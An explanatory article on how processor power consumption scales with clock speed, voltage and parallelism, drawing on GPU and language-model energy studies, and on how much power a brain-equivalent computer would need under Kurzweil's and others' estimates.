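# How computer power consumption rises with speed, and how much power a human-equivalent machine would need

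## What has to be estimated, and the quantities involved

The power consumption of a computer is the rate at which it uses electrical energy, nearly all of which ends up as heat. It depends on how many calculations the machine carries out each second and how much energy each one uses. For a single processor, power rises much faster than speed. Engineers care about power consumption because heat limits how fast a chip can run and because electricity costs money. A more speculative question is how much power a computer would need to equal a human brain.

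The brain runs on about 20 watts. Published estimates for an equivalent computer have reached gigawatts, including for the kind of machine that the American inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast for the 2020s. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor and would power fifty million brains. Some of the gap reflects real differences in hardware, but much of it comes from people meaning different things by "equal to a brain", so the terms need to be defined before calculating the power required.

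### Power, energy and operations

Energy is measured in joules (J). Lifting a small apple by one metre takes about one joule. Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts (W), and one watt is one joule per second. A 10-watt bulb therefore uses 10 joules every second and 36,000 joules in an hour. We measure a machine's power in watts and the energy it needs for a whole task, such as answering a question, in joules. At 20 watts, the brain uses about half a kilowatt-hour a day, about as much as a 2,000-watt kettle uses in a quarter of an hour.

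An operation is one basic arithmetic step, such as adding two numbers. An operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 3.5 × 1.2, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The computing rate is the number of operations per second, written FLOP/s when they are floating-point. A person who takes ten seconds to do each sum by hand has a computing rate of 0.1 operations per second, while a laptop's rate is roughly a trillion.

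Energy efficiency is the number of operations a machine performs per joule. Manufacturers usually quote it as operations per second per watt, which is equivalent because a watt is one joule per second. In 1951, UNIVAC I carried out 1,905 operations per second on 125 kilowatts, which is 0.015 operations per joule, or about 66 joules per operation. A Fujitsu chip of 2005 did 51 billion operations per second on 3 watts, or 17 billion per joule. Efficiency had risen more than a trillionfold in 54 years, so an estimate of power means little without the year of the hardware it assumes.

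### The formula

Nearly every estimate of this kind comes down to one multiplication:

**power = operations per second × joules per operation × facility overhead**

The last factor, overhead, covers cooling and the losses in converting grid power into the form chips use. An overhead of 1.25 means the building draws another 25 watts for every 100 watts that reach the computers.

A machine that performs 10^15 operations per second at 2 × 10^-12 joules each needs 2,000 watts, or 2,500 with an overhead factor of 1.25, which is a little more than the kettle. If someone else estimates that the same job takes a million times as many operations, the requirement rises to 2.5 gigawatts with the same hardware. To perform 10^15 operations per second on the brain's 20 watts, with no overhead, a machine could use only 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation, a hundredth of the amount in the first example.

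The joules per operation should include the energy for memory and for moving data, and the operation count should include only operations the machine completes, which can be far fewer than the peak rate on the data sheet. Published wattages often leave out cooling. An "operation" is not a standard unit, because multiplying two short, imprecise numbers takes much less energy than multiplying two long ones. Raising a processor's clock speed also increases the energy per operation, so the factors in the formula are not independent.

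### What "speed" can mean

Clock speed, measured in hertz, is how many times per second a processor's circuits step. A 3-gigahertz chip steps three billion times a second. Raising the clock speed takes a lot more power.

A designer can raise the computing rate without changing the clock speed by adding processors that run side by side, which is known as parallelism. The brain is an extreme case. *The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) puts human neural processing at several hundred cycles per second, against several billion for digital technology, so the brain's cycle rate is lower by a factor of around ten million. But *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) puts the brain at a hundred trillion connections all working at once, each performing about 200 calculations per second, which gives a computing rate of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

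A machine could also think faster than a human, getting more thought done in an hour. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, imagined a thousand scientists, each operating a thousand times faster than people do, for whom one year would be like a millennium. Running a mind at a thousand times human pace takes a thousand times as many operations per second. If the energy per operation stays the same, it also takes a thousand times the power, though the energy per thought doesn't change. Before comparing a thinking machine's wattage with the brain's 20 watts, one should divide it by how many times faster than a human the machine thinks.

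### What "human-equivalent" can mean

A computer may equal a brain in computing rate, meaning that it performs as many operations per second as the brain is thought to perform. This sense is the easiest to put into the formula but the hardest to pin down, because a brain has no specified number of operations per second. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, considered four groups of definitions for "FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain" and found problems with all of them. Its report instead estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough, in principle, to perform the brain's tasks, which is a looser standard.

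A second kind of equality is simulating the brain's biology. A program computes the activity of model neurons and of synapses, the junctions between them, and the number of operations depends on how much detail the simulation includes. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists estimates that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008 of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop thought most plausible. The highest estimate is ten million times the lowest, so the power calculated from the formula varies by the same factor.

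Finally, a machine may equal a person in the work it does, regardless of how it does it. Eric Drexler partly used this standard in 2018, when he compared AI systems built for narrow tasks with the parts of the brain that do similar things. AI Impacts gives his conclusion as a basic functional capacity of less than 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. One can also compare the energy an AI system uses to translate a page or fix a bug with the energy a person uses to do the same job, without estimating the brain's operations.

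The estimate for the most detailed simulation is ten billion times Drexler's figure. On identical hardware, a machine that met Drexler's figure would run off a household socket, while one that ran the simulation would need more electricity than the world generates. No plausible change in assumptions about chips or cooling would alter the answer that much, so the first thing to check about any published figure is which meaning of "human-equivalent" it uses.

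A machine that equals the brain in one respect need not equal it in others. Kurzweil mentions a 2023 Google cloud system that could carry out roughly 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second. That is 2,600 times his 2005 estimate of 10^16 for the brain, but speed alone did not enable the system to do the work of 2,600 people.

### What Kurzweil predicted, and for when

Kurzweil's best-known hardware forecast is about price. Under his law of accelerating returns, the amount of computing that a fixed sum buys grows exponentially, and the rate of growth itself increases. He estimates the brain's computing capacity and extends the curve to the year in which $1,000 buys that much. In 2001 he used the 2 × 10^16 calculations per second given above. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he used 10^16, which he thought enough to reproduce the function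 of every brain region. Simulating each neuron and connection would take far more: 10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 10^2 transactions per second × 10^3 calculations per transaction, or 10^19 calculations per second. His dates for the $1,000 machine are based on the lower figure.

Secondary sources give those dates variously as 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2025. Three of the four do go back to his hardware forecasts.

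In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil expected a $1,000 personal computer to match the brain by around 2020. A chapter of the same book set in 2019 puts the price of a matching computer at $4,000 in 1999 dollars, and this is probably the origin of the earliest date. In the running text of the 2001 essay, personal computers reach brain capacity "by around 2020", but the listed results of his mathematical model give 2023. In the opening chapter of the 2005 book, he expected supercomputers to have the hardware by the end of the 2000s and machines the size of a personal computer to have it by the end of the 2010s, but the appendix again gives 2023. He returned to "around 2020" in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), an article he wrote for Scientific American.

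His own formula can decide between them. For the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in a given year, he fitted this curve to twentieth-century machines:

10^(6.00 × (20.40 / 6.00)^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11.00)

The model gives about 1.1 × 10^15 for 2020, roughly a tenth of the brain figure Kurzweil used in 2005 and less than a tenth of the one he used in 2001. For 2023 it gives 1.1 × 10^16. The model therefore supports 2023, and 2020 looks like a round number that remained in use. Kurzweil pointed out in 2001 that even an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain figure would shift the date by only a few years.

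The year 2025 appears in an undated list of Kurzweil's predictions published by Computerwoche, a German computing magazine. According to the list, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2020, and computers would be able to simulate the entire human brain in 2025. The closest prediction in his own books is about software. In 2005 he expected "effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s" and a detailed understanding of how every brain region works "within two decades", which also means by 2025. Attaching that year to the $1,000 machine therefore confuses two predictions. His hardware curve has no milestone in 2025, by which time $1,000 was supposed to buy the computing power of about five brains.

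The confusion over the year has a limited effect on an estimate of power, because the computing rate is 10^16 in either case and the date affects only how efficient the hardware is. The ambiguity of the word "calculation" matters more. Kurzweil noted in 2001 that his projections from 2000 onward assume the simple calculations of a neural network, which he reckoned were at least a hundred times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. Reading his 10^16 calculations as 10^16 FLOP is therefore the estimator's choice, and it could overstate the computing needed.

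Computing prices have fallen more slowly than the 2005 curve required. The formula called for a gain of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when the earlier book came out, and he gives a doubling time of about sixteen months instead of his earlier figure of a year. That leaves the $1,000 machine short of the curve's 2023 level by a factor of twenty. Closing the gap at the newer pace would take nearly six more years, until about 2029, which is a rough estimate from his figures rather than a date he gave. The 2005 book also contains more than one curve. AI Impacts' reconstruction of the argument in its main text has $1,000 buying about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, while the appendix formula gives nearly 3 × 10^18 for 2030.

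Kurzweil separates his prediction of human-level AI by 2029 from his predictions about hardware. Since 1999 he has held that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. In a 2001 reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, reproduced in the forum post *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked*, he expected $1,000 hardware to be able to emulate the brain by 2020 but wrote that the software would take until around 2030. In his essay of the same year, he described brain-level hardware as a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability.

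The schedule he gave Scientific American had the average personal computer already equal to 1,000 brains by 2029, when the software for intelligence would be largely mastered. A wattage calculated for the $1,000 machine therefore estimates the power needed for a given computing rate. It could be far too high or far too low for a system that does a person's work.

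## Working out how power rises with a processor's clock speed

A chip uses more energy for the same addition at 3 gigahertz than at 2 gigahertz, mainly because the faster clock needs a higher voltage. In most real chips, over most of their range, power grows more slowly than the cube of clock speed, although the textbook rule, which follows from simple physics, is that it grows as the cube.

### Why switching uses energy

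A processor consists of tiny electrical switches, called transistors, joined by wires. A wire represents a 1 when it is at the supply voltage and a 0 when it is at zero volts. In CMOS, the circuit design that nearly all processors use, one transistor connects a wire to the supply and another connects it to ground. Only one of the two is on at a time, so in an ideal circuit no current flows while the wire keeps its value. Changing the value takes energy because charge has to move.

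The wire and the transistors it feeds have a capacitance C, the amount of charge they hold per volt. To raise the wire from 0 to V, the supply delivers a charge of C × V at voltage V, which takes C × V² of energy. The wire stores only half of this, because its voltage starts at zero and averages V/2 while it charges. The other half becomes heat in the transistor. When the wire drops back to 0, its charge drains to ground and the stored half becomes heat too. LibreTexts' *Speed and power in CMOS circuits* derives the same total, CV² for each full cycle, by integrating the current over time. *Basics of Energy & Power Dissipation*, by Yalamanchili, Mukhopadhyay and Chowdhary, shows that this energy doesn't depend on the transistor's resistance, so a transistor with lower resistance charges the wire faster but wastes the same amount of energy.

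Multiplying the energy per cycle by the number of cycles per second gives the switching power:

**P = a × C × V² × f**

Here C is the capacitance of the whole chip, f is the clock speed, and a is the share of the capacitance that goes through a full cycle in each clock step. Most wires keep their value from one step to the next, so a is well below 1. (Texts that count every change of a bit, rather than every full cycle up and down, put a ½ in front.)

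A chip that draws 100 watts at 2 gigahertz and 1 volt must charge and discharge 50 nanofarads of capacitance in every clock step. If a typical wire has a capacitance of one femtofarad, or 10^-15 farads, the chip charges and discharges fifty million wires two billion times a second.

Lowering the clock speed alone reduces power but doesn't save switching energy on a given task, because the same number of wires has to switch. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts the energy per operation to a quarter.

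### Why a faster clock needs more voltage

Each clock step has to last long enough for signals to get through the longest chain of logic gates, the small circuits that combine bits. In a simple adder, for example, the carry passes from digit to digit, and the answer is wrong if the next step begins before the last carry arrives. Yalamanchili and colleagues count 2N + 1 gate delays for an N-bit adder of this kind, which makes 9 for 4 bits and 65 for 32 bits.

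The way to shorten the delay on a finished chip is to raise the voltage, which drives more current and fills the wires sooner. A transistor only conducts properly above a threshold voltage, Vt, so the speed depends on how far the supply exceeds it. In the standard approximation, delay is proportional to V / (V − Vt)², and the highest workable clock speed is proportional to the inverse:

**f ∝ (V − Vt)² / V**

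When V is much larger than Vt, this reduces to f ∝ V. Substituting V ∝ f into the switching formula gives P ∝ f² × f = f³, the cube law. Most scheduling research has treated power as speed raised to a constant exponent greater than 1, and *An Experimental Comparison of Speed Scaling Algorithms with Deadline Feasibility Constraints* (2013) singles out an exponent of 3 because of the cube law.

Real transistors depart from the approximation in both directions. In small transistors, the charge carriers reach a top speed, so raising the voltage increases the clock speed by less. *Timely CPU Scheduling for Computation-intensive Status Updates* (2025) therefore replaces the square in the formula with an exponent between 1 and 2, typically 1.3 to 1.5 for chips with 0.25-micrometre features.

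If the exponent is 2, a chip with a threshold of 0.3 volts and a supply of 1 volt needs 1.26 volts to run its clock 50 percent faster, and its power rises roughly as f^2.2. If the exponent is 1.4, the chip needs 1.62 volts, and its power rises as f^3.4. An exponent of 3 for power is a convenient value between these two results, but a chip's power can rise faster than the cube of its clock speed.

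### Taking a 100-watt chip from 2 to 3 gigahertz

Suppose all of the chip's 100 watts is switching power. The clock speeds up by a factor of 1.5. If the voltage rises in proportion, power rises by a factor of 1.5³ = 3.375, to about 338 watts. If the voltage needs to rise by only 20 percent, the factor is 1.5 × 1.2² = 2.16, which gives 216 watts. The effective exponent is the n for which 1.5^n equals the factor by which power rises. With the smaller voltage rise, it is ln 2.16 / ln 1.5, or about 1.9.

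| Voltage at 3 GHz | Power | Energy per clock step | Effective exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 150 W | 50 nJ | 1 |
| 20% higher | 216 W | 72 nJ | 1.9 |
| 50% higher | 338 W | 112.5 nJ | 3 |

At 2 gigahertz the chip uses 50 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per clock step. If it completes 1,000 operations in each step, each operation uses 50 trillionths of a joule. At the higher clock speed, this rises to 72 trillionths with the smaller voltage increase and 112.5 with the larger. A job that took an hour and 100 watt-hours at 2 gigahertz then takes 40 minutes and either 144 or 225 watt-hours. An estimate of the power based only on the clock speeds could therefore be wrong by more than half.

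### Where the cube law fails

Transistors need a minimum voltage to switch reliably. Once a chip reaches that minimum, slowing its clock further reduces power only in proportion to clock speed, because the voltage cannot drop any lower. For Nvidia's B200, a current AI chip, *Joule is FLOP* (2026) reports a voltage curve that is flat at low clock speeds and steepens sharply near the top speed. Predictions of power that assume voltage is proportional to clock speed are therefore badly wrong.

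There is also a ceiling, since too much voltage damages the circuit. Banerjee, in *Lecture 9, ECE 122A, VLSI Principles*, lists a higher supply voltage among the ways to speed up a circuit, with a warning about reliability. This rules out long extrapolations. The cube law gives 12,500 watts for the 100-watt chip at 10 gigahertz, but reaching that speed would take 5 volts on a chip built for 1, and the chip would fail long before. (Thermodynamics also puts a price on speed, at energies far below those of present chips.)

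Some current leaks through a transistor even when it is off. The power this wastes doesn't follow the cube law. It equals the supply voltage times the leakage current, even when the chip is idle, so the energy a task loses to leakage grows with the time the task takes. A designer could get more speed from the same supply voltage by lowering the transistors' threshold voltage, but leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls. Leakage also rises with temperature, so a chip that runs fast and hot leaks more.

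Finally, memory doesn't speed up with the processor, because it has its own clock and often its own voltage. A faster processor clock doesn't help while the processor is waiting for data, but it still raises the processor's power. For jobs that spend time waiting on memory, the energy per useful operation therefore rises faster than the switching formula suggests.

### Why running slowly can also waste energy

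Leakage and the other constant loads mean that a very slow chip is inefficient too. Call the constant power P0 and the switching power k × f^n. One clock step takes 1/f seconds, so the energy per step is the total power divided by f:

**E = P0 / f + k × f^(n − 1)**

The P0 term falls as the clock speeds up, because each step spends less time leaking. The switching term rises, provided n is greater than 1. Their sum is therefore a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the clock speed that uses the least energy:

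**f\* = (P0 / (k × (n − 1)))^(1/n)**

The total power at that speed is P0 × n / (n − 1). Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) derive this in *The Joule Point* for graphics processors (GPUs), the highly parallel chips that run most AI models, and point out that k cancels. Under a cube law (n = 3), the total power at the optimum is therefore always 1.5 times P0.

Suppose 20 of the example chip's 100 watts are constant and the other 80 follow the cube law. Then k is 10 watts per cubic gigahertz, and the optimal clock speed is 1 gigahertz.

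| Clock speed | Constant power | Switching power | Total | Energy per step | Time for a job that takes 1 hour at 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 GHz | 20 W | 0.2 W | 20.2 W | 81 nJ | 8 hours |
| 0.5 GHz | 20 W | 1.3 W | 21.3 W | 43 nJ | 4 hours |
| 1 GHz | 20 W | 10 W | 30 W | 30 nJ | 2 hours |
| 2 GHz | 20 W | 80 W | 100 W | 50 nJ | 1 hour |
| 3 GHz | 20 W | 270 W | 290 W | 97 nJ | 40 minutes |

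Halving the clock from 2 to 1 gigahertz cuts the energy used for the same work by 40 percent. Slowing it further to a quarter of a gigahertz uses more energy than running at 2 gigahertz, even though the chip draws the least power at the slowest speed.

The less power a chip leaks, the lower the clock speed at which it uses the least energy per step. *Energy-aware Fixed-Priority Multi-core Scheduling for Real-time Systems* (2015) models the power of Intel's XScale, a low-power processor, as a constant plus a term that rises with the cube of clock speed. It finds a critical speed of 0.297 gigahertz, below which slowing down no longer saves energy. That figure implies that the constant part would be only about 5 percent of the power at 1 gigahertz. A minimum operating voltage can raise the best speed, because once the voltage stops falling, so does the switching energy per step, and slowing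 the clock further only adds leakage energy.

This assumes that the constant power stops when the job does. If the chip stays on and idles, finishing early saves only the difference between its constant power under load and its idle power. When the two are nearly equal, running at a slow clock speed uses little extra energy.

Lowering a phone's clock speeds can make a task take longer without saving energy. Zhang, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Mobile DVFS Governors on LLM Inference Performance*, ran small language models on Google's Pixel 7 phones at 2,808 combinations of processor, graphics and memory clocks, and compared these with the phones' automatic control. For a prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) and a reply of 256, the automatic settings took 115 seconds, while the best fixed combination took 42.5 seconds and used the same energy. The automatic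 settings were slower because the clocks spiralled downward. Each controller responded to low utilisation by cutting its component's clock, which left the other component waiting and lowered its utilisation in turn.

### How steep the rise is on real processors

For older processors, an exponent can be worked out from published tables of clock speed and voltage. *Power-Aware Real-Time Scheduling upon Identical Multiprocessor Platforms* (2007) has one for Transmeta's Crusoe TM5400, a laptop chip that ran from 200 megahertz at 1.10 volts to 700 megahertz at 1.65 volts. Its power figures equal V² × f to the last digit, so they were calculated rather than measured, and they leave out leakage. The same table covers Intel's StrongARM SA-1100, whose voltage rose from 1.30 to 1.50 volts between 180 and 206 megahertz, in almost exact proportion to clock speed. Yalamanchili and colleagues list settings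 for AMD's A10-5800, from 900 megahertz at 0.75 volts to 2,400 megahertz at 1 volt. Applying V² × f to these settings gives another estimate of switching power alone.

Apartsin and Aperstein measured power and throughput while running 20 AI models on Nvidia GPUs, setting each card to eight different power caps (limits on the watts it may draw). Their formula for total power is a constant plus a term proportional to throughput raised to an exponent. The median exponent was 1.4 on the small L4 card, 5.2 on the A100 and 8.0 on the A10G.

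The larger values don't necessarily show that power rises faster than the cube of clock speed, because they describe only the power above the floor, which was about 120 watts on a fully loaded A100 rated at 400 watts. They also relate power to throughput, which can rise more slowly than clock speed when memory is slow. The fitting procedure capped the values at 8, and 41 of the 173 fits reached that cap.

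Total power is a better basis for comparison. At its most efficient cap, the A100 used 29 percent less energy per inference (one pass of the model) and took 1.24 times as long, so its power must have fallen to 0.71 / 1.24, or 57 percent, of the uncapped level. The A10G saved 31 percent and took 1.22 times as long. The exponents in the last two rows of the table come from these figures.

| Processor | Range | Effective exponent |
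|---|---|---|
| StrongARM SA-1100 | 180–206 MHz | 3.4 |
| Crusoe TM5400 | 200–700 MHz | 1.65 |
| AMD A10-5800, whole range | 900–2,400 MHz | 1.6 |
| AMD A10-5800, lowest step | 900–1,100 MHz | 1.2 |
| AMD A10-5800, highest step | 1,800–2,400 MHz | 1.9 |
| Nvidia A100 | most efficient cap to uncapped | 2.6 |
| Nvidia A10G | most efficient cap to uncapped | 2.9 |

Only the StrongARM's power rises as fast as the cube of clock speed, and only over a 14 percent range of speeds. The two large GPUs come fairly close to the cube law near the top of their range. Over a wide range, the older chips' power is closer to f^1.6, so doubling the clock speed would triple the power, while the cube law predicts an eightfold increase.

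Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026), in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, support the gentler rise. They varied the clock speeds of four Nvidia GPUs, from the A40 to the H200, while the chips simulated the motion of molecules or ran a stress test. No single power law fitted the results. Power rose linearly with clock speed up to a transition speed, which depended on the chip and the job, and above that it grew with the square of the excess speed. This model usually matched the measurements to within 1 percent. On an Intel Ice Lake server processor, power rose linearly over the whole range they tested. They attribute the departure from a cubic rise to leakage, the voltage floor and the power management that manufacturers build into the chips.

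The right exponent for an estimate depends on where in its speed range the chip is running. A value between 2 and 3 is reasonable for a large GPU near its top speed, and a value close to 1 for a chip at its voltage floor. An exponent of 3 is best used as a pessimistic estimate for a chip pushed beyond its normal speed.

### Clock experiments on language models

A language model works in two stages. In prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. In decode it generates the reply one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token. A faster clock therefore speeds up prefill much more than decode.

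Liu, Zapater and colleagues (2025), in *GreenLLM*, measured the energy used by both stages on a server with eight A100s. They ran the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B at clock speeds from 210 to 1,410 megahertz, with the memory clock fixed. Energy use followed a U-shaped curve in both stages. For prefill, it dropped steeply as the clock rose from 400 megahertz or less, reached a broad minimum at 950 to 1,050, and climbed again beyond about 1,100 to 1,200. Decode used the least energy at lower speeds. When they replayed real chat requests at five per second, holding the clock near 750 megahertz cut total energy by about 47 percent compared with Nvidia's default control, which keeps the clock near its maximum.

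Liu and colleagues start from the cube law, but the curve they fit to the measured power also has square, linear and constant terms. The U shape doesn't show which exponent is right, because any exponent above 1 produces one when there is a constant load. A minimum at 1,000 megahertz would follow from a pure cube law if 42 percent of the power at top speed were constant, or equally well from a square law if 33 percent were. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that running at the top clock speed wastes energy, but weak evidence for the cube law.

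They also built a controller that adjusts the decode clock every 20 milliseconds so the chip runs only as fast as response times require. It saved 28 to 34 percent on traffic recorded from Microsoft's Azure cloud. On Alibaba's chat traffic, the saving fell from 27.5 percent at one request per second to 6.8 percent at ten, because a busy server has little room to slow down.

Maliakel, Ilager and Brandic (2025) report a more extreme result in *Characterizing LLM Inference Energy-Performance Tradeoffs across Workloads and GPU Scaling*. They ran five models on a newer Nvidia card and cut its clock from 2,842 to 180 megahertz. Energy fell by about 42 percent, while total response time grew by only 1 to 6 percent. Decode, which took up most of the time, hardly slowed.

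The direction of this result fits a job that waits on memory, but its size is hard to believe. Prefill slowed by only 7 to 26 percent on average when the clock was set to a sixteenth of its top speed, though a stage limited by arithmetic should have slowed many times over. Some runs finished sooner at 960 megahertz than at full speed. Perhaps fixed delays took much longer than the arithmetic in these short prompts, or the card didn't hold the clock speed it was set to. Either way, the 42 percent shouldn't be applied to other systems.

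Training a model is a more even workload. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (January 2026) split the training of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 into 46 small programs, called kernels, and measured each on an Nvidia RTX 3080 Ti at many combinations of core and memory clock speeds. Using one setting for each whole pass through the model saved only about 2 percent of the energy without slowing training. Choosing the clock speeds separately for each kernel saved 14.6 percent with a slowdown of 0.6 percent.

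The gain came from kernels that needed either a fast core or fast memory, but not both. A step that applies a simple function to each number ran just as fast with the core at 630 megahertz, under a third of its maximum, and used 33 percent less energy. Several large matrix multiplications needed a fast core clock but not fast memory. However, changing the clock on that machine took over 100 milliseconds, too long to do between short kernels, so achieving the 14.6 percent gain would require faster switching.

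Saving more energy soon required much larger slowdowns. A 10 percent slowdown saved 27.5 percent, and a 30 percent slowdown saved 35 percent. The largest saving was 36.9 percent, for a job that took 84 percent longer. At that setting the card drew 34 percent of its normal power and ran at 54 percent of its normal speed, so power rose with speed to an exponent of about 1.8. This is well below the exponent of 3 in a cube law, even with both clocks chosen to save as much energy as possible.

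The U shape also appears in small devices. *Pagoda* (2025) tested 96 combinations of settings on an AI computer meant for use outside data centres, and found that it used the least energy per floating-point operation at 0.7 gigahertz, below the default of 1.3 gigahertz.

### What power caps can save

Under a power cap, a chip lowers its clock speed and voltage until its power use is within the limit. Apartsin and Aperstein found that energy per inference was lowest with the cap at 46 percent of rated power on the A100 and 43 percent on the A10G. The best cap barely depended on the model, so a single fixed cap for all 20 models used less than 1 percent extra energy on the A100. Their closed-form formula, with a floor of 120 watts and an exponent of about 5, puts the A100's best cap at 150 watts. The measured value was 184 watts, so the formula gives only a rough estimate, and finding the best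 cap still requires testing.

Afzal and colleagues found power caps less useful. In their stress test on an H200, setting the clock directly gave 100 billion operations per joule, compared with 80 billion under a cap. Many of their molecular simulations never drew enough power to reach the cap, so lowering it had no effect.

The two findings are compatible. Apartsin and Aperstein kept their cards fully loaded, and when they compared power caps with clock settings on the A10G, energy use differed by at most about 3 percent where the ranges overlapped. A cap also can't go below the manufacturer's minimum, which on the H100 is 350 watts, half the card's rated power.

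The savings are smaller when the rest of the machine is included. With another 100 to 200 watts per GPU for the host computer, its memory and the network, Apartsin and Aperstein put the A100's best cap at about 57 percent and the saving at 12 to 18 percent. Like leakage, the extra equipment draws power for as long as the job lasts, so finishing sooner saves more energy than it would for the GPU alone.

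Operators seldom use these settings, for financial reasons. A $12,000 A100 would have to run for about 43 years before its electricity, at $80 per megawatt-hour, cost as much as the card. Capping each card's power means buying 1.24 times as many cards to do the same work, and customers who rent GPUs by the hour save nothing by running them slowly. An estimate for a commercial data centre should therefore assume chips running close to full power, unless the electricity supply limits the site.

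## Working out the power of many processors running together

Two identical processors do twice the work of one and draw twice the power. Running one processor at twice its clock speed also doubles the work, but takes eight times the power under the cube law. Until about 2005, manufacturers could largely ignore this difference because each new generation of transistors let them raise clock speeds without making chips give off much more heat per unit of area.

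### Why clock speeds stopped rising

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor, and its voltages, by the same factor. If the factor is 1.4, which is about one generation's progress, the transistor's capacitance and switching time both fall by that factor, and the shorter switching time allows a clock 1.4 times as fast. Putting these changes into the formula for switching power gives (1/1.4) × (1/1.4)² × 1.4, or about half the power per transistor. Each transistor also takes up half the area, so the power per square millimetre of chip stays the same.

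Engineers call this Dennard scaling. It meant that a chip of the same size and wattage could hold twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as often. This is consistent with the cube law, because the cube law describes one finished chip at different clock speeds, while Dennard scaling compares chips from different generations.

Leakage ended the pattern, because a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold voltage, and leakage grows tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts the threshold drops. (The 60 is a physical limit on how sharply a conventional transistor can turn off at room temperature.) Lowering the threshold by one more generation's worth, from 0.3 to 0.21 volts, would therefore raise leakage 8 to 30 times.

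Supply voltages fell from 5 volts around 1990 to a little over 1 volt by 2005, and have fallen only slightly since. At a fixed voltage, shrinking the transistors by a factor of 1.4 raises the power per square millimetre by 40 percent if the clock speed stays the same. If the clock speed also rises by a factor of 1.4, the power per square millimetre doubles.

Intel's first Pentium ran at up to 66 megahertz in 1993. By 2004 its Pentium 4 had reached 3.8 gigahertz, 58 times the clock speed. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz version that October, and in 2005 it began selling desktop chips with two cores, which are complete processors on the same chip. The fastest desktop chips since then have reached only about 6 gigahertz, in short bursts.

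### How parallelism changes the exponent

When a job divides evenly among identical processors, adding more of them doesn't change the energy per operation. Power therefore rises in proportion to the computing rate, so the exponent is 1, however steeply each processor's power rises with its clock speed.

Parallelism can reduce the power needed for a given computing rate. Under a pure cube law, two processors at half the clock speed compute as fast as one at full speed and use a quarter of the power. The saving is smaller when each chip also draws constant power. The earlier example chip, with 20 watts of constant power, draws 100 watts at 2 gigahertz. Two of these chips at 1 gigahertz draw 60 watts in total. Four at half a gigahertz draw 85 watts, because each added chip draws another 20 watts of constant power.

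Designers of large machines rely heavily on this approach. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, has ranked first since June 2026 on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest computers. Its processors have 304 cores each and run at 1.55 gigahertz, less than half the clock speed of the 2004 Pentium 4. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*, quotes 60.3 trillion FLOP/s at 690 watts for each processor. That is 2.3 watts per core and 128 operations per core in every clock step, so each core also performs operations in parallel.

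### Raising the computing rate a millionfold

Suppose a processor performs 10^10 operations per second on 100 watts, and a job needs 10^16 operations per second, a million times as many. Here are four ways to try to reach that rate, with the cube law applied to every change of clock speed.

| Processors | Clock speed | Total power | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 times as fast | 10^20 W | 10,000 J |
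| 500,000 | Twice as fast | 400 MW | 40 nJ |
| 1,000,000 | Unchanged | 100 MW | 10 nJ |
| 2,000,000 | Half as fast | 25 MW | 2.5 nJ |

The 10^20 watts in the first row is not an estimate of any real machine's power use, because a single processor sped up that much could not exist. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts humanity's entire power use at about 2 × 10^13 watts, and the processor would need five million times as much. If it had started at 2 gigahertz, light would travel only 150 nanometres in each clock step, a tiny fraction of the width of a chip.

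A million ordinary processors would need 100 megawatts, which a power station can supply. This is high by current standards because the example processor performs only 100 million operations per joule. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists the LineShine supercomputer at 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s and 42.2 megawatts, or 52 billion operations per joule. At that efficiency, the same computing speed would need about 190 kilowatts.

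Estimates in gigawatts therefore come from assuming a very large number of operations per second, a lot of energy for each, or both, and not from the cube law. Under that law, a single 100-watt processor would use a gigawatt if its clock ran 215 times as fast, but nobody proposes to build one. A machine made of the example processors would use a gigawatt at 10^17 operations per second. One as efficient as LineShine would use that much at 5 × 10^19, nearly three times the combined rate of all 500 machines on the June 2026 list.

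### What the leading supercomputers draw

The TOP500 ranks machines by their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test program that solves a huge set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. The top ten did not change between the June and November 2026 lists (TOP500, 2026). The table gives the five fastest machines and Fugaku, the ninth, with their power consumption from the June list.

| Machine | Country | Computing rate (10^15 FLOP/s) | Power | Operations per joule |
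|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2,198 | 42.2 MW | 52 billion |
| El Capitan | United States | 1,809 | 29.7 MW | 61 billion |
| Frontier | United States | 1,353 | 24.6 MW | 55 billion |
| Aurora | United States | 1,012 | 38.7 MW | 26 billion |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1,000 | 15.8 MW | 63 billion |
| Fugaku | Japan | 442 | 29.9 MW | 15 billion |

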